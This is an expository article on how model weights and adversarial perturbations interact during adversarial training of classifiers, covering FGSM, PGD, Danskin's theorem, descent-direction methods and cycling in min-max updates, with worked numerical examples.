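# How model weights and adversarial perturbations evolve together during adversarial training, and why the process is hard to analyse

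## How do the weights and the perturbations affect each other during adversarial training?

Adversarial training aims to make machine-learning models resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. The model is trained on inputs perturbed, within a size limit, to raise its current loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, because a change too faint for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a picture with high confidence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. On images perturbed to mislead it, accuracy fell to 6.4%. After adversarial training, a network of the same design still labelled 89.3% correctly under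 the strongest attack they tried.

In adversarial training, the most damaging perturbation depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that control its behaviour. Each training step changes the weights, so it can also change the perturbations, and the new perturbations determine the next change to the weights. Ordinary training has no such loop because the weights do not affect the training images.

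### Losses, gradient steps and perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and returns a label. Its weights, written together as $\theta$, determine which label each input gets. For an example whose correct label $y$ is known, the loss $\ell(\theta, x, y)$ is small when the classifier gives the right label with confidence and large when it gives a wrong one with confidence. Training lowers the average loss by many small adjustments. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ lists the slope of the loss in each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

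$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, x, y).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step length. In practice, each step uses the average loss over a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent.

The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, which lists how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter while the weights stayed the same. An attacker can therefore raise the loss with the same calculus the trainer uses, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes to the pixels. The usual limit on its size uses the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

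Even under such a limit, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. The change in output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

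### The objective and one round of training

Adversarial training aims at weights that do well under the worst allowed perturbation. For $N$ training examples the objective is

$$\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The function $R$ is the robust loss. The inner maximisation is the search for the worst $\delta_i$ with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights that minimise $R$. Mądry and colleagues favoured this min-max form because a robust loss close to zero guarantees that no perturbation within the limit fools the classifier on those examples, whatever algorithm an attacker uses.

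Nobody has a formula for the inner maximum when the model is a neural network, so training uses an attack that approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, requires the least computation. One round of training with FGSM works as follows.

1. Take a batch of examples and the current weights $\theta_t$.
2. For each example compute the input gradient and set $\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta_t, x, y))$, so that every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
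3. Compute the weight gradient of the average loss at the perturbed inputs $x + \delta$, treating these inputs as ordinary data, and take one gradient step to $\theta_{t+1}$.
4. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

FGSM approximates the loss as linear around $x$. This gives the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, but not for networks. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples computed on its own weights, but 19.6% of those computed on an older network without adversarial training. If FGSM had found the worst perturbation each time, the examples from the older network could not have caused more errors.

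Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with several short ones. Starting from a point $x^0$ within the limit, it repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left[x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta_t, x^k, y))\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of one attack step and $\Pi$ cuts back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. (The name speaks of descent, though here the steps climb the loss.) The rest of the training round is the same. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on a scale where pixel values run to 255. Each weight update then costs seven gradient computations in the input before the one in the weights.

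It helps to have one symbol for the whole attack. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, write it as a perturbation operator $Q_\theta$, the map from an input and its label to the perturbed input that attacks the model with weights $\theta$. With PGD, $Q_\theta$ is the one-step map applied $k$ times over. A training update on the full data set then reads

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y_i)\right]_{\theta = \theta_t}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = Q_{\theta_t}(x_i, y_i) \text{ held fixed}.$$

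The weights enter the attacked loss $\ell(\theta, Q_\theta(x, y), y)$ twice, once through the classifier and once through the attack. The update differentiates only through the classifier, so it ignores how the step will change the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this early. Even differentiating through FGSM would not capture that change, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They also tried differentiable attacks, such as adding a scaled gradient, but training on these helped less, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

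### The feedback

The weights $\theta_t$ determine the operator $Q_{\theta_t}$, which determines the perturbed inputs. Those inputs determine the gradient that produces $\theta_{t+1}$, and the new weights define a new operator. Goodfellow and colleagues described this loop in practical terms, writing that they "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" to match the current model. Tian and Mao describe each update as an ordinary gradient step on perturbed data whose distribution (the induced distribution) shifts with $\theta_t$.

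Tian and Mao are largely responsible for identifying the feedback loop between weights and perturbations as an obstacle to theory. In *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions*, Tian and Mao (2025) write that the interaction between the two kinds of update complicates the dynamics. Tian's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2025), which has a chapter on the same work, calls the resulting trajectories "very difficult" to analyse. In *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to settings such as the learning-rate schedule and the length of training. Sabelli attributes this to the dependence of each update on the perturbation, but this is an interpretation of other people's experiments, none of which isolates the feedback as the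 cause.

Whether the state of training includes the perturbations depends on what happens to them after each weight update. In the procedures above, the computer discards each perturbation and searches from scratch when the example next comes up. With a deterministic attack, the new perturbation is a function of the current weights. With a random starting point, which Mądry and colleagues draw anew at each visit, the perturbation is random, but its distribution still depends only on the current weights. Under plain gradient descent, the state of training is therefore just $\theta_t$, and the perturbations "evolve" only as a consequence of changes in the weights.

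Other algorithms carry perturbations over from one update to the next, so the state of the training process includes the perturbations as well as the weights. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) summarises a 2019 method that updates the weights and the image perturbations in the same backward pass (the computation that yields the gradients). Two runs of such an algorithm could have identical weights at some moment and still develop differently afterwards because their stored perturbations differ. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, storing one perturbation per image would add about 47 million numbers to the state.

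Tracking only $\theta_t$ simplifies the analysis somewhat, but the shape of $Q_\theta$ still makes it difficult.

### A worked example with two weights

Take logistic regression with two inputs. The classifier computes the score $w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and answers $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$. The worst perturbation in the maximum norm shifts each input against the sign of its weight, $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Substituting it gives the robust loss in closed form, as Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write it:

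$$R(w) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1}\right), \qquad \|w\|_1 = |w_1| + |w_2|.$$

Suppose there is a single training example $x = (0.4, 0.3)$ with $y = 1$, and that $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$ and the initial weights are $w = (1, -0.5)$. The signs of the weights are $(+, -)$, so the worst perturbation is $(-0.1, +0.1)$ and the model trains on $(0.3, 0.4)$. The score for this perturbed input is $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. A gradient step on the logistic loss adds the perturbed input times $1/(1 + e^{\text{score}})$, here 0.475, to the weights, bringing them to about $(1.143, -0.310)$. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

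| Updates so far | Weights | Worst perturbation | Training input | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, −0.500) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.644 |
| 1 | (1.143, −0.310) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.590 |
| 2 | (1.276, −0.132) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.542 |
| 3 | (1.402, +0.036) | (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.502 |
| 4 | (1.520, +0.114) | (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.482 |

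The perturbation stays the same through the first two weight updates. The third update changes the second weight from about −0.13 to +0.04. Because the weight's sign flips, the perturbation jumps to $(-0.1, -0.1)$, and the second coordinate of the training input drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the largest change the size limit permits. A change in the weight from −0.001 to +0.001 would have produced the same jump, so the training input is a discontinuous function of the weights.

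This change in the perturbation barely affects the loss. At the weights after the third update, the old perturbation gives a loss of 0.499 and the new one 0.502. But it roughly halves the next step in the second weight, which the fourth update raises by 0.079 instead of the 0.157 that the old perturbation would have produced. The robust loss is continuous, but its slope, which gradient descent uses to compute each update, is not. Exactly at $w_2 = 0$, every value of the second perturbation coordinate between −0.1 and +0.1 gives the same loss, so there is no unique worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for differentiating with the perturbed input held fixed, requires a unique one.

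The maximum norm causes part of this. Under a Euclidean limit, the kind Sabelli studies, the worst perturbation for this classifier points along $-w/\|w\|_2$ and changes direction smoothly as long as the weights are not all zero. Over the same third update, its second coordinate would have moved from +0.010 to −0.003.

In a network, the perturbation can jump without any weight changing sign. Each step of PGD moves a pixel up or down by $\alpha$ or leaves it alone, and the projection can only cut it back to the edge of its range. From a given starting point, $k$ steps can therefore end at only finitely many images. So as the weights vary, $Q_\theta(x, y)$ must stay constant over whole regions of weight space and jump at the borders between them. These jumps may well be large. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found many separate local maxima with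 nearly equal loss values, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. They took the nearly equal values as a sign that PGD solves the inner problem well enough, which is reasonable if only the loss matters. But it also means that quite different perturbations are nearly tied for the highest loss, and they may give different weight gradients.

### What an analysis would have to deliver

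A theory of these dynamics must establish whether training converges. In the two-weight example, the robust loss fell at every update, but it can approach zero only as the weights grow without limit, so at most their direction can converge. With a network and many examples, the loss may not fall at every update, because an update that lowers the loss on the current perturbations may also change which perturbations are worst. Feng and Paudice add that random batches and inexact attacks complicate the analysis further, so they and several others study gradient descent without randomness.

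An analysis also has to determine which solution training reaches, since many settings of the weights can have a robust loss near zero. In the example, every update after the flip is a positive multiple of $(0.3, 0.2)$, so the weights turn towards that direction, which is about $(0.83, 0.55)$ at unit length. Ordinary training on the unperturbed point would turn them towards $(0.8, 0.6)$. Without the flip, the perturbation would have stayed at its initial value and the weights would have turned towards $(0.6, 0.8)$.

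Finally, the theory has to predict how the solution performs on new data under attack, which can't be determined from a single training point. One can treat the robust loss like any other loss and apply the standard bounds on the gap between training and test performance. Tian objects that many of these bounds cover the worst model a given architecture could represent and don't account for how training reached the model it found.

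## Does each weight update reduce the worst-case loss?

A weight update that holds the perturbations fixed can lower the loss on those perturbations and still raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified such updates with Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about the slope of a function defined as a maximum.

### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example, so that the robust loss $R(\theta)$ is one maximum, and let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that attain it. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in the weights for every allowed perturbation, and that the weight gradient is continuous in the weights and the perturbation together. Under these conditions $R$ has a slope in every direction $h$, given by

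$$R'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The slope is one-sided: it is the rate at which $R$ changes as the weights start to move from $\theta$ in the direction $h$. If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then $R$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and

$$\nabla R(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The right-hand side contains no term for how $\delta^*$ changes with $\theta$, because at the current weights $R$ has the same slope as the loss with $\delta^*$ held fixed. $R$ is a maximum over a set that includes $\delta^*$, so it is never below this fixed-perturbation loss, and the two are equal at the current weights. If their slopes differed there, $R$ would fall below the fixed-perturbation loss on one side. The slopes must therefore agree, however $\delta^*$ moves as the weights change.

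Most image classifiers violate the differentiability condition because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, which creates kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks take up no volume in weight space and that training will never reach one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires a perturbation that actually attains the maximum.

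### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that does not require a unique maximiser. They concluded that if $\bar\delta$ is any perturbation that attains the maximum, and the weight gradient at $\bar\delta$ is not zero, then the negative of that gradient is a descent direction, meaning that a short enough step along it lowers the robust loss.

Their proof substitutes $h = +\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x+\bar\delta, y)$ into Danskin's formula and obtains a positive slope of at least $\|h\|^2$. This shows that the robust loss rises along $h$, but not that it falls along $-h$. When there are several maximisers, the slopes along $h$ and $-h$ need not be negatives of each other, because each is a separate maximum over $S^*(\theta)$.

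Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that the corollary is false. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course by one of that paper's authors, gives a counterexample that fits on one line:

$$R(\theta) = \max_{-1 \le \delta \le 1} \theta\delta = |\theta|.$$

At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ attains the maximum. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so the direction given by the corollary is $-1$, and moving in that direction increases $|\theta|$. This refutes the corollary, but it is not very worrying on its own, because $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum and no other direction does better.

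With two weights, a training step can also raise the robust loss even when a step in another direction would lower it. Suppose perturbations $A$ and $B$ tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients $(1, 1)$ at $A$ and $(-2, 1)$ at $B$. If the attack returns $A$, training steps along $-(1, 1)$. The loss at $A$ falls at rate 2, but the loss at $B$ changes at rate $-(1,1)\cdot(-2,1) = +1$, so the robust loss, which is the larger of the two, rises. If the attack returns $B$ instead, the step along $(2, -1)$ raises the loss at $A$ at rate 1.

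A direction that lowers both losses does exist. The convex hull of the two gradients is the line segment between them, which consists of all their weighted averages. Its shortest vector is $(0, 1)$, which is two thirds of $(1, 1)$ plus one third of $(-2, 1)$. A step along $-(0, 1)$ lowers both losses at rate 1. In general, Danskin's formula implies that minus the shortest vector in the hull is the direction of steepest descent for the worst-case loss, unless that vector is zero.

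Ordinary adversarial training still makes progress in this example. We assume that the two losses are linear near the tie and both start at 0, and that the learning rate is 0.1. Each update uses whichever perturbation is currently worst.

| Updates so far | Gradient just used | Weights | Loss at $A$ | Loss at $B$ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
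| 2 | (−2, 1) | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, −0.3) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Three steps along $-(0, 1)$ would have reached the same weights, with the robust loss falling by 0.1 each time. The ordinary updates used $(1, 1)$ twice and $(-2, 1)$ once, so their movements in the first coordinate cancelled. Cevher remarks in his lectures that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice, and such cancellation may be part of the reason. In a network the gradients change from step to step, so the cancellation may not be exact. Whether such alternation can turn into cycling is a separate question.

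Theory also covers the tied case when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for logistic regression but not for neural networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the robust loss, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the loss and never rises above it. A sufficiently short step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the best weights, even when it raises the loss.

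Exact ties are also rare. By Danskin's theorem, $R$ is Lipschitz near any point, so it has an ordinary gradient at almost every setting of the weights. Wherever that gradient exists, all tied perturbations must give the same weight gradient, and the corollary holds. Near-ties are a more realistic concern. In the example above, suppose $A$'s loss exceeds $B$'s by a small gap $\tau$. A step of $-\eta(1, 1)$ changes the robust loss from $\tau$ to the larger of $\tau - 2\eta$ and $\eta$. The loss falls only if $\eta < \tau$, so a descent direction exists, but the learning rate may be far too large for a step in that direction to reduce the loss.

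Near-ties appear to be common in networks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, it ended at perturbations that were far apart but had similar losses. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows the same pattern as evidence that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. But a near-tie is harmless if the weight gradients at the tied perturbations point in similar directions. In the example they conflict, since their inner product is $-1$. Neither set of measurements compares the weight gradients, so we can't tell from them how often an update raises the robust loss.

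### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method that uses several maximisers. It computes many strong perturbations instead of one and combines their weight gradients to find a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. A plain average of the gradients can fail to do this. If the gradient at $B$ were $(-4, 1)$, the average would be $(-1.5, 1)$, and a step against it would raise the loss at $A$. DDi requires extra attacks, which add to an inner search that already takes up most of the computation.

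*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, robustness rose more steeply early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. These networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the batch. PGD training still performed better on networks with both ReLUs and batch normalisation, which current theory cannot explain, according to the paper. So far, DDi has shown an advantage mainly in the setting its theory was built for, while standard image classifiers use both ReLUs and batch normalisation.

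Evidence from text classifiers is less favourable. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested DDi on film reviews and found that the trained models were extremely overconfident, which interferes with an attack's search. To correct for this, the paper divided the model's raw scores by a constant while the attack searched, then tested the resulting examples on the unmodified model. Against one of the four attacks, accuracy with DDi fell from 66.7% to 22.9% after this correction. An ordinarily trained classifier reached 21.1% under the same correction, and one trained with PGD reached 25.7%. Attacks on text replace words or characters, so the result does not carry over directly to images. Still, a gain in measured robustness is poor evidence for better descent unless someone has checked that the attack works properly on the model.

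### When the attack stops short

So far we have assumed that the attack finds a global maximiser of the loss. PGD, however, runs for a fixed number of steps, and the perturbation $\hat\delta$ it returns may be only a local maximiser or not a maximiser at all.

Mądry and colleagues dealt with local maxima by shrinking the allowed set of perturbations. Around a local maximum there is a smaller region in which it is the global maximum, and Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. An update can then lower the worst loss within the region while a higher maximum elsewhere stays the same or rises. As further support, they reported that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But that loss is only a lower bound on the robust loss, and the gap can be very large when the attack is weak. For example, their wide CIFAR-10 network trained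 with FGSM labelled 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

If the attack stops before it reaches even a local maximum, the weight gradient itself is slightly wrong, and for smooth losses the error has a formula. Write $r = \nabla_\delta \ell(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y)$ for the input gradient that remains where the attack stops. If the perturbation is a smooth function of the weights, with derivative matrix $J = d\delta/d\theta$, the chain rule gives

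$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(\theta, x+\delta(\theta), y) = \nabla_\theta \ell + J^{\top} \nabla_\delta \ell.$$

At a maximum strictly inside the allowed set, $\nabla_\delta \ell = 0$, so the second term is zero even though $J$ is not. This is Danskin's result again, and it also holds for the value of a local maximum. When the attack stops early, $r$ is not zero and the second term remains.

Implicit differentiation supplies $J$ without a formula for the maximiser. The exact maximiser $\delta^*(\theta)$ satisfies $\nabla_\delta \ell(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta), y) = 0$ for all nearby weights. Differentiating this equation in $\theta$ gives $C + HJ = 0$, where $H = \nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\ell$ holds the second derivatives in the perturbation and $C = \nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\ell$ the mixed ones. If $H$ is invertible,

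$$J = -H^{-1}C.$$

Near the maximum $r \approx H(\hat\delta - \delta^*)$. Expanding the weight gradient around $\hat\delta$ and substituting then yields

$$\nabla R(\theta) \approx \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) + J^{\top} r.$$

So $J^\top r$ is, to first order, the term that the ordinary update leaves out. For example, if $\ell = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and the size limit is large enough not to constrain $\delta$, the maximiser is $\delta^* = \theta$ and the robust loss is $\theta^2/2$, which has slope 1 at $\theta = 1$. An attack that stops at $\hat\delta = 0.8$ gives a weight gradient of only 0.8. Here $r = 0.2$ and $J = 1$, so adding $J^\top r = 0.2$ gives the correct slope of 1.

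The same derivative also affects the curvature of the robust loss, even when the attack is exact. Differentiating the weight gradient gives $\nabla^2 R = \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\ell - C^\top H^{-1} C$. At a maximum $H$ is negative definite, so the second term can only add curvature. In the example, the loss at a fixed perturbation is linear in $\theta$, but the robust loss is quadratic. Ignoring the attacker's response therefore doesn't change the direction of an infinitesimal step, but it leaves out a limit on the step's length.

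There are good reasons to omit the correction in practice. It would require solving a linear system in $H$ for each example, with 3,072 unknowns for a CIFAR-10 image, as well as mixed derivatives that link every pixel to every weight. If the attack has nearly converged, $r$ is small in the directions that matter, so the correction adds little. Under the maximum norm, the perturbations of many pixels are at $\pm\varepsilon$ and stay there when the weights change slightly, so their rows of $J$ are zero. The formula for $J$ also assumes a smooth interior maximum, which does not exist in a ReLU network. Between kinks, the network's scores are linear in the input, so the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is convex in the input. A convex function cannot have a strict maximum in the interior of a region, so strict maxima lie at kinks or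 on the boundary, where the formula fails.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that a badly chosen $\hat\delta$ can also stop training altogether. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta^2$ with $|\delta| \le 1$ and $\theta = 1$. An attack that starts at $\delta = 0$ stays there because the input gradient is zero. The weight gradient there is $\delta^2 = 0$, so the weights do not change either, even though the robust loss is $\theta$ and has slope 1 with respect to $\theta$. A random start would avoid this. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, but that training with them still gives good robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

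### How accurate does the attack have to be?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how far an attack is from finished. Their first-order stationary condition is the number

$$c(\hat\delta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (\delta - \hat\delta)\cdot r = \varepsilon\|r\|_1 - \hat\delta \cdot r.$$

$c$ is how much the loss could still rise within the size limit if it were linear around $\hat\delta$. It equals zero when every pixel either has zero gradient or is already at the bound its gradient points towards. This gives $c$ a known target, whereas the maximum loss is unknown. Computing $c$ requires only the input gradient.

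They used $c$ in a convergence bound. The bound assumes that gradients change at a limited rate and that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ everywhere in the allowed set. Then $\hat\delta$ lies within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the true maximiser. If the weight gradient changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of change in the input, its error is at most $L_x\sqrt{c/\mu}$. The average squared gradient of the robust loss over $T$ updates is then at most the sum of a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and a term proportional to $L_x^2 c/\mu$ that does not shrink with further training. So training approaches a point where the robust loss is flat, to within a tolerance set by the attack's accuracy, but the bound does not guarantee that the loss falls at each update.

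Strong concavity is a restrictive assumption. It allows only one maximum per example, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many, and it contradicts the local convexity of ReLU networks described above. The value of $c$ also does not distinguish a poor local maximum from the global one, since it is zero at both. It is more useful as a practical gauge. Wang and colleagues found that accurately solved attacks are necessary only later in training, and designed a schedule that starts with a loose threshold on $c$ and tightens it towards zero.

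### How abruptly the gradient can change

Without strong concavity the maximiser can jump, and the gradient of the robust loss jumps with it. Liu and colleagues (2020) bounded the size of the jump. Let $L_\theta$ be the most the weight gradient can change per unit of change in the weights, with the input fixed. For any two settings of the weights where the gradients exist,

$$\|\nabla R(\theta_1) - \nabla R(\theta_2)\| \le L_\theta \|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_x.$$

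The first term comes from changing the weights while keeping the old perturbation. The second comes from switching to the new perturbation, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ from the old one because both are within the size limit. The second term does not shrink as the weights get closer together.

The standard argument that gradient descent lowers a loss at every step holds only if that term is zero, in which case any learning rate below $2/L_\theta$ works. When the term is not zero, the argument gives no such threshold. In the two-weight logistic example from the previous section, the jump in the affected coordinate is as large as the bound allows, because the training input shifts by the full $2\varepsilon$ in that coordinate.

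Since the bound grows with $\varepsilon$, larger perturbations should make optimisation harder. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that large values of $\varepsilon$ kept networks from escaping poor regions near their initial weights, left large gradients in the final stage of training, and led to sharper minima. In one test on MNIST, with perturbations up to size 4 in the Euclidean norm, training with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight, failed to converge at a learning rate of 0.001 when $\varepsilon$ was constant. Increasing $\varepsilon$ gradually made training less sensitive to the learning rate, and repeating this increase periodically also improved robust accuracy without extra computation.

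The theorem and the measurements are less closely connected than they appear. An upper bound limits how much the gradient could jump but doesn't show how often it does. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, objected that the theory does not explain the scattered gradients in ReLU networks, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero. Liu and colleagues replied that an appendix treats ReLU networks separately. The experiments also vary $\varepsilon$, which changes both how hard the task is and how far the perturbations can jump, so they don't separate the two effects.

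### An attacker with a different goal

All of these arguments assume that the robust loss is the right thing to reduce. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Users care about the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot minimise this error directly because it is flat almost everywhere, so training uses cross-entropy as a surrogate. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error.

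Minimising an upper bound on the error is useful in training because it limits the error. But an attacker who maximises the same bound need not raise the error. Cevher illustrates this with four classes, the first of them correct. One perturbation yields the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and fools the classifier. Another yields (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) and does not. The cross-entropy is 0.71 for the first perturbation and 1.35 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the one that fails.

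Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the margin $\max_{j \ne y}\, [h_j(x+\delta) - h_y(x+\delta)]$, where $h_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$. The margin is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one, so a perturbation that maximises it causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation can. Their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one attack towards each wrong class, keeps the perturbation with the largest margin, and takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the weights. The game is non-zero-sum because the attacker and the network optimise different functions.

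On CIFAR-10, BETA's advantage over PGD training depends on when training stops. Cevher's lectures compare ten-step versions of the two methods by their accuracy under APGD, an adaptive variant of the PGD attack. At the best point of each run, accuracy was 44.3% for BETA and 44.4% for PGD. By the end of training, it had fallen to 44.1% for BETA and 42.6% for PGD. With ten classes, BETA needs nine attacks for every one that PGD training runs.

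Danskin's theorem also no longer applies in general when the attacker maximises the margin instead of the cross-entropy. With two classes, cross-entropy increases with the margin, so the same perturbation maximises both and the change of objective makes no difference. With more classes, the perturbation that maximises the margin is generally not a stationary point of the cross-entropy. The term $J^\top \nabla_\delta \ell$ then remains even when the attack is solved exactly, and BETA's weight step omits it.

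## Can the two updates cycle without converging?

In the tied example of the last section, training alternated between two perturbations and still made progress, because their weight gradients cancelled in only one coordinate. If the gradients cancel completely, the updates can repeat forever without making progress. The simplest game that shows this has one weight $w$, one perturbation $\delta$ and the loss $w\delta$. The trainer changes $w$ to lower the loss and the attacker changes $\delta$ to raise it.

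### One weight against one perturbation

Suppose both players take gradient steps at the same moment:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta\, w_t.$$

When we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$w_{t+1}^2 + \delta_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(w_t^2 + \delta_t^2).$$

The pair is stationary only at $(0,0)$, and every step moves it further from that point. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair circles the origin in about 63 steps, and its distance from the origin grows by 37% each time around. Learning rates that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, which *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) describes as a common choice, don't stop the distance from growing, because the factor $1+\eta^2$ is above 1 for any $\eta$.

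If the attacker moves first and the trainer responds to the new perturbation, so that $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\delta_{t+1}$, the quantity $w^2 + \delta^2 + \eta w\delta$ stays constant. For $\eta < 2$, this keeps the pair on an ellipse around the origin instead of a spiral. At $\eta = 0.1$, its distance from the origin varies by only about 5%, so it neither diverges nor converges. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results for this game and shows that the average of the alternating iterates approaches $(0,0)$, at a distance that shrinks like $1/(\eta t)$. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the boundedness to many variables, with loss $x^\top B y$ and learning rates below 2 divided by the largest singular value of $B$. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating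 Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves that the averages still converge when the players' choices are constrained, at rate $1/T$ over $T$ rounds with a small constant step, provided the game has an equilibrium in the interior of the allowed set.

The attacker in these games remembers its last perturbation and adjusts it slightly. In standard adversarial training it starts afresh each time and looks for the best response, the choice that is optimal while the other player's choice stays fixed. For the product game with $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$ the best response is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so the weight update becomes

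$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t).$$

If $w = 0.05$ and $\eta\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first update changes $w$ to $-0.05$, the second changes it back to $0.05$, and the cycle repeats forever. Gradient descent on the robust loss $\varepsilon|w|$ keeps overshooting the minimum, and the loss never changes. The weight always ends up within $\eta\varepsilon$ of zero, so a smaller learning rate shrinks the cycle. This makes it milder than the elliptical orbit above, where a smaller learning rate only makes each turn take longer.

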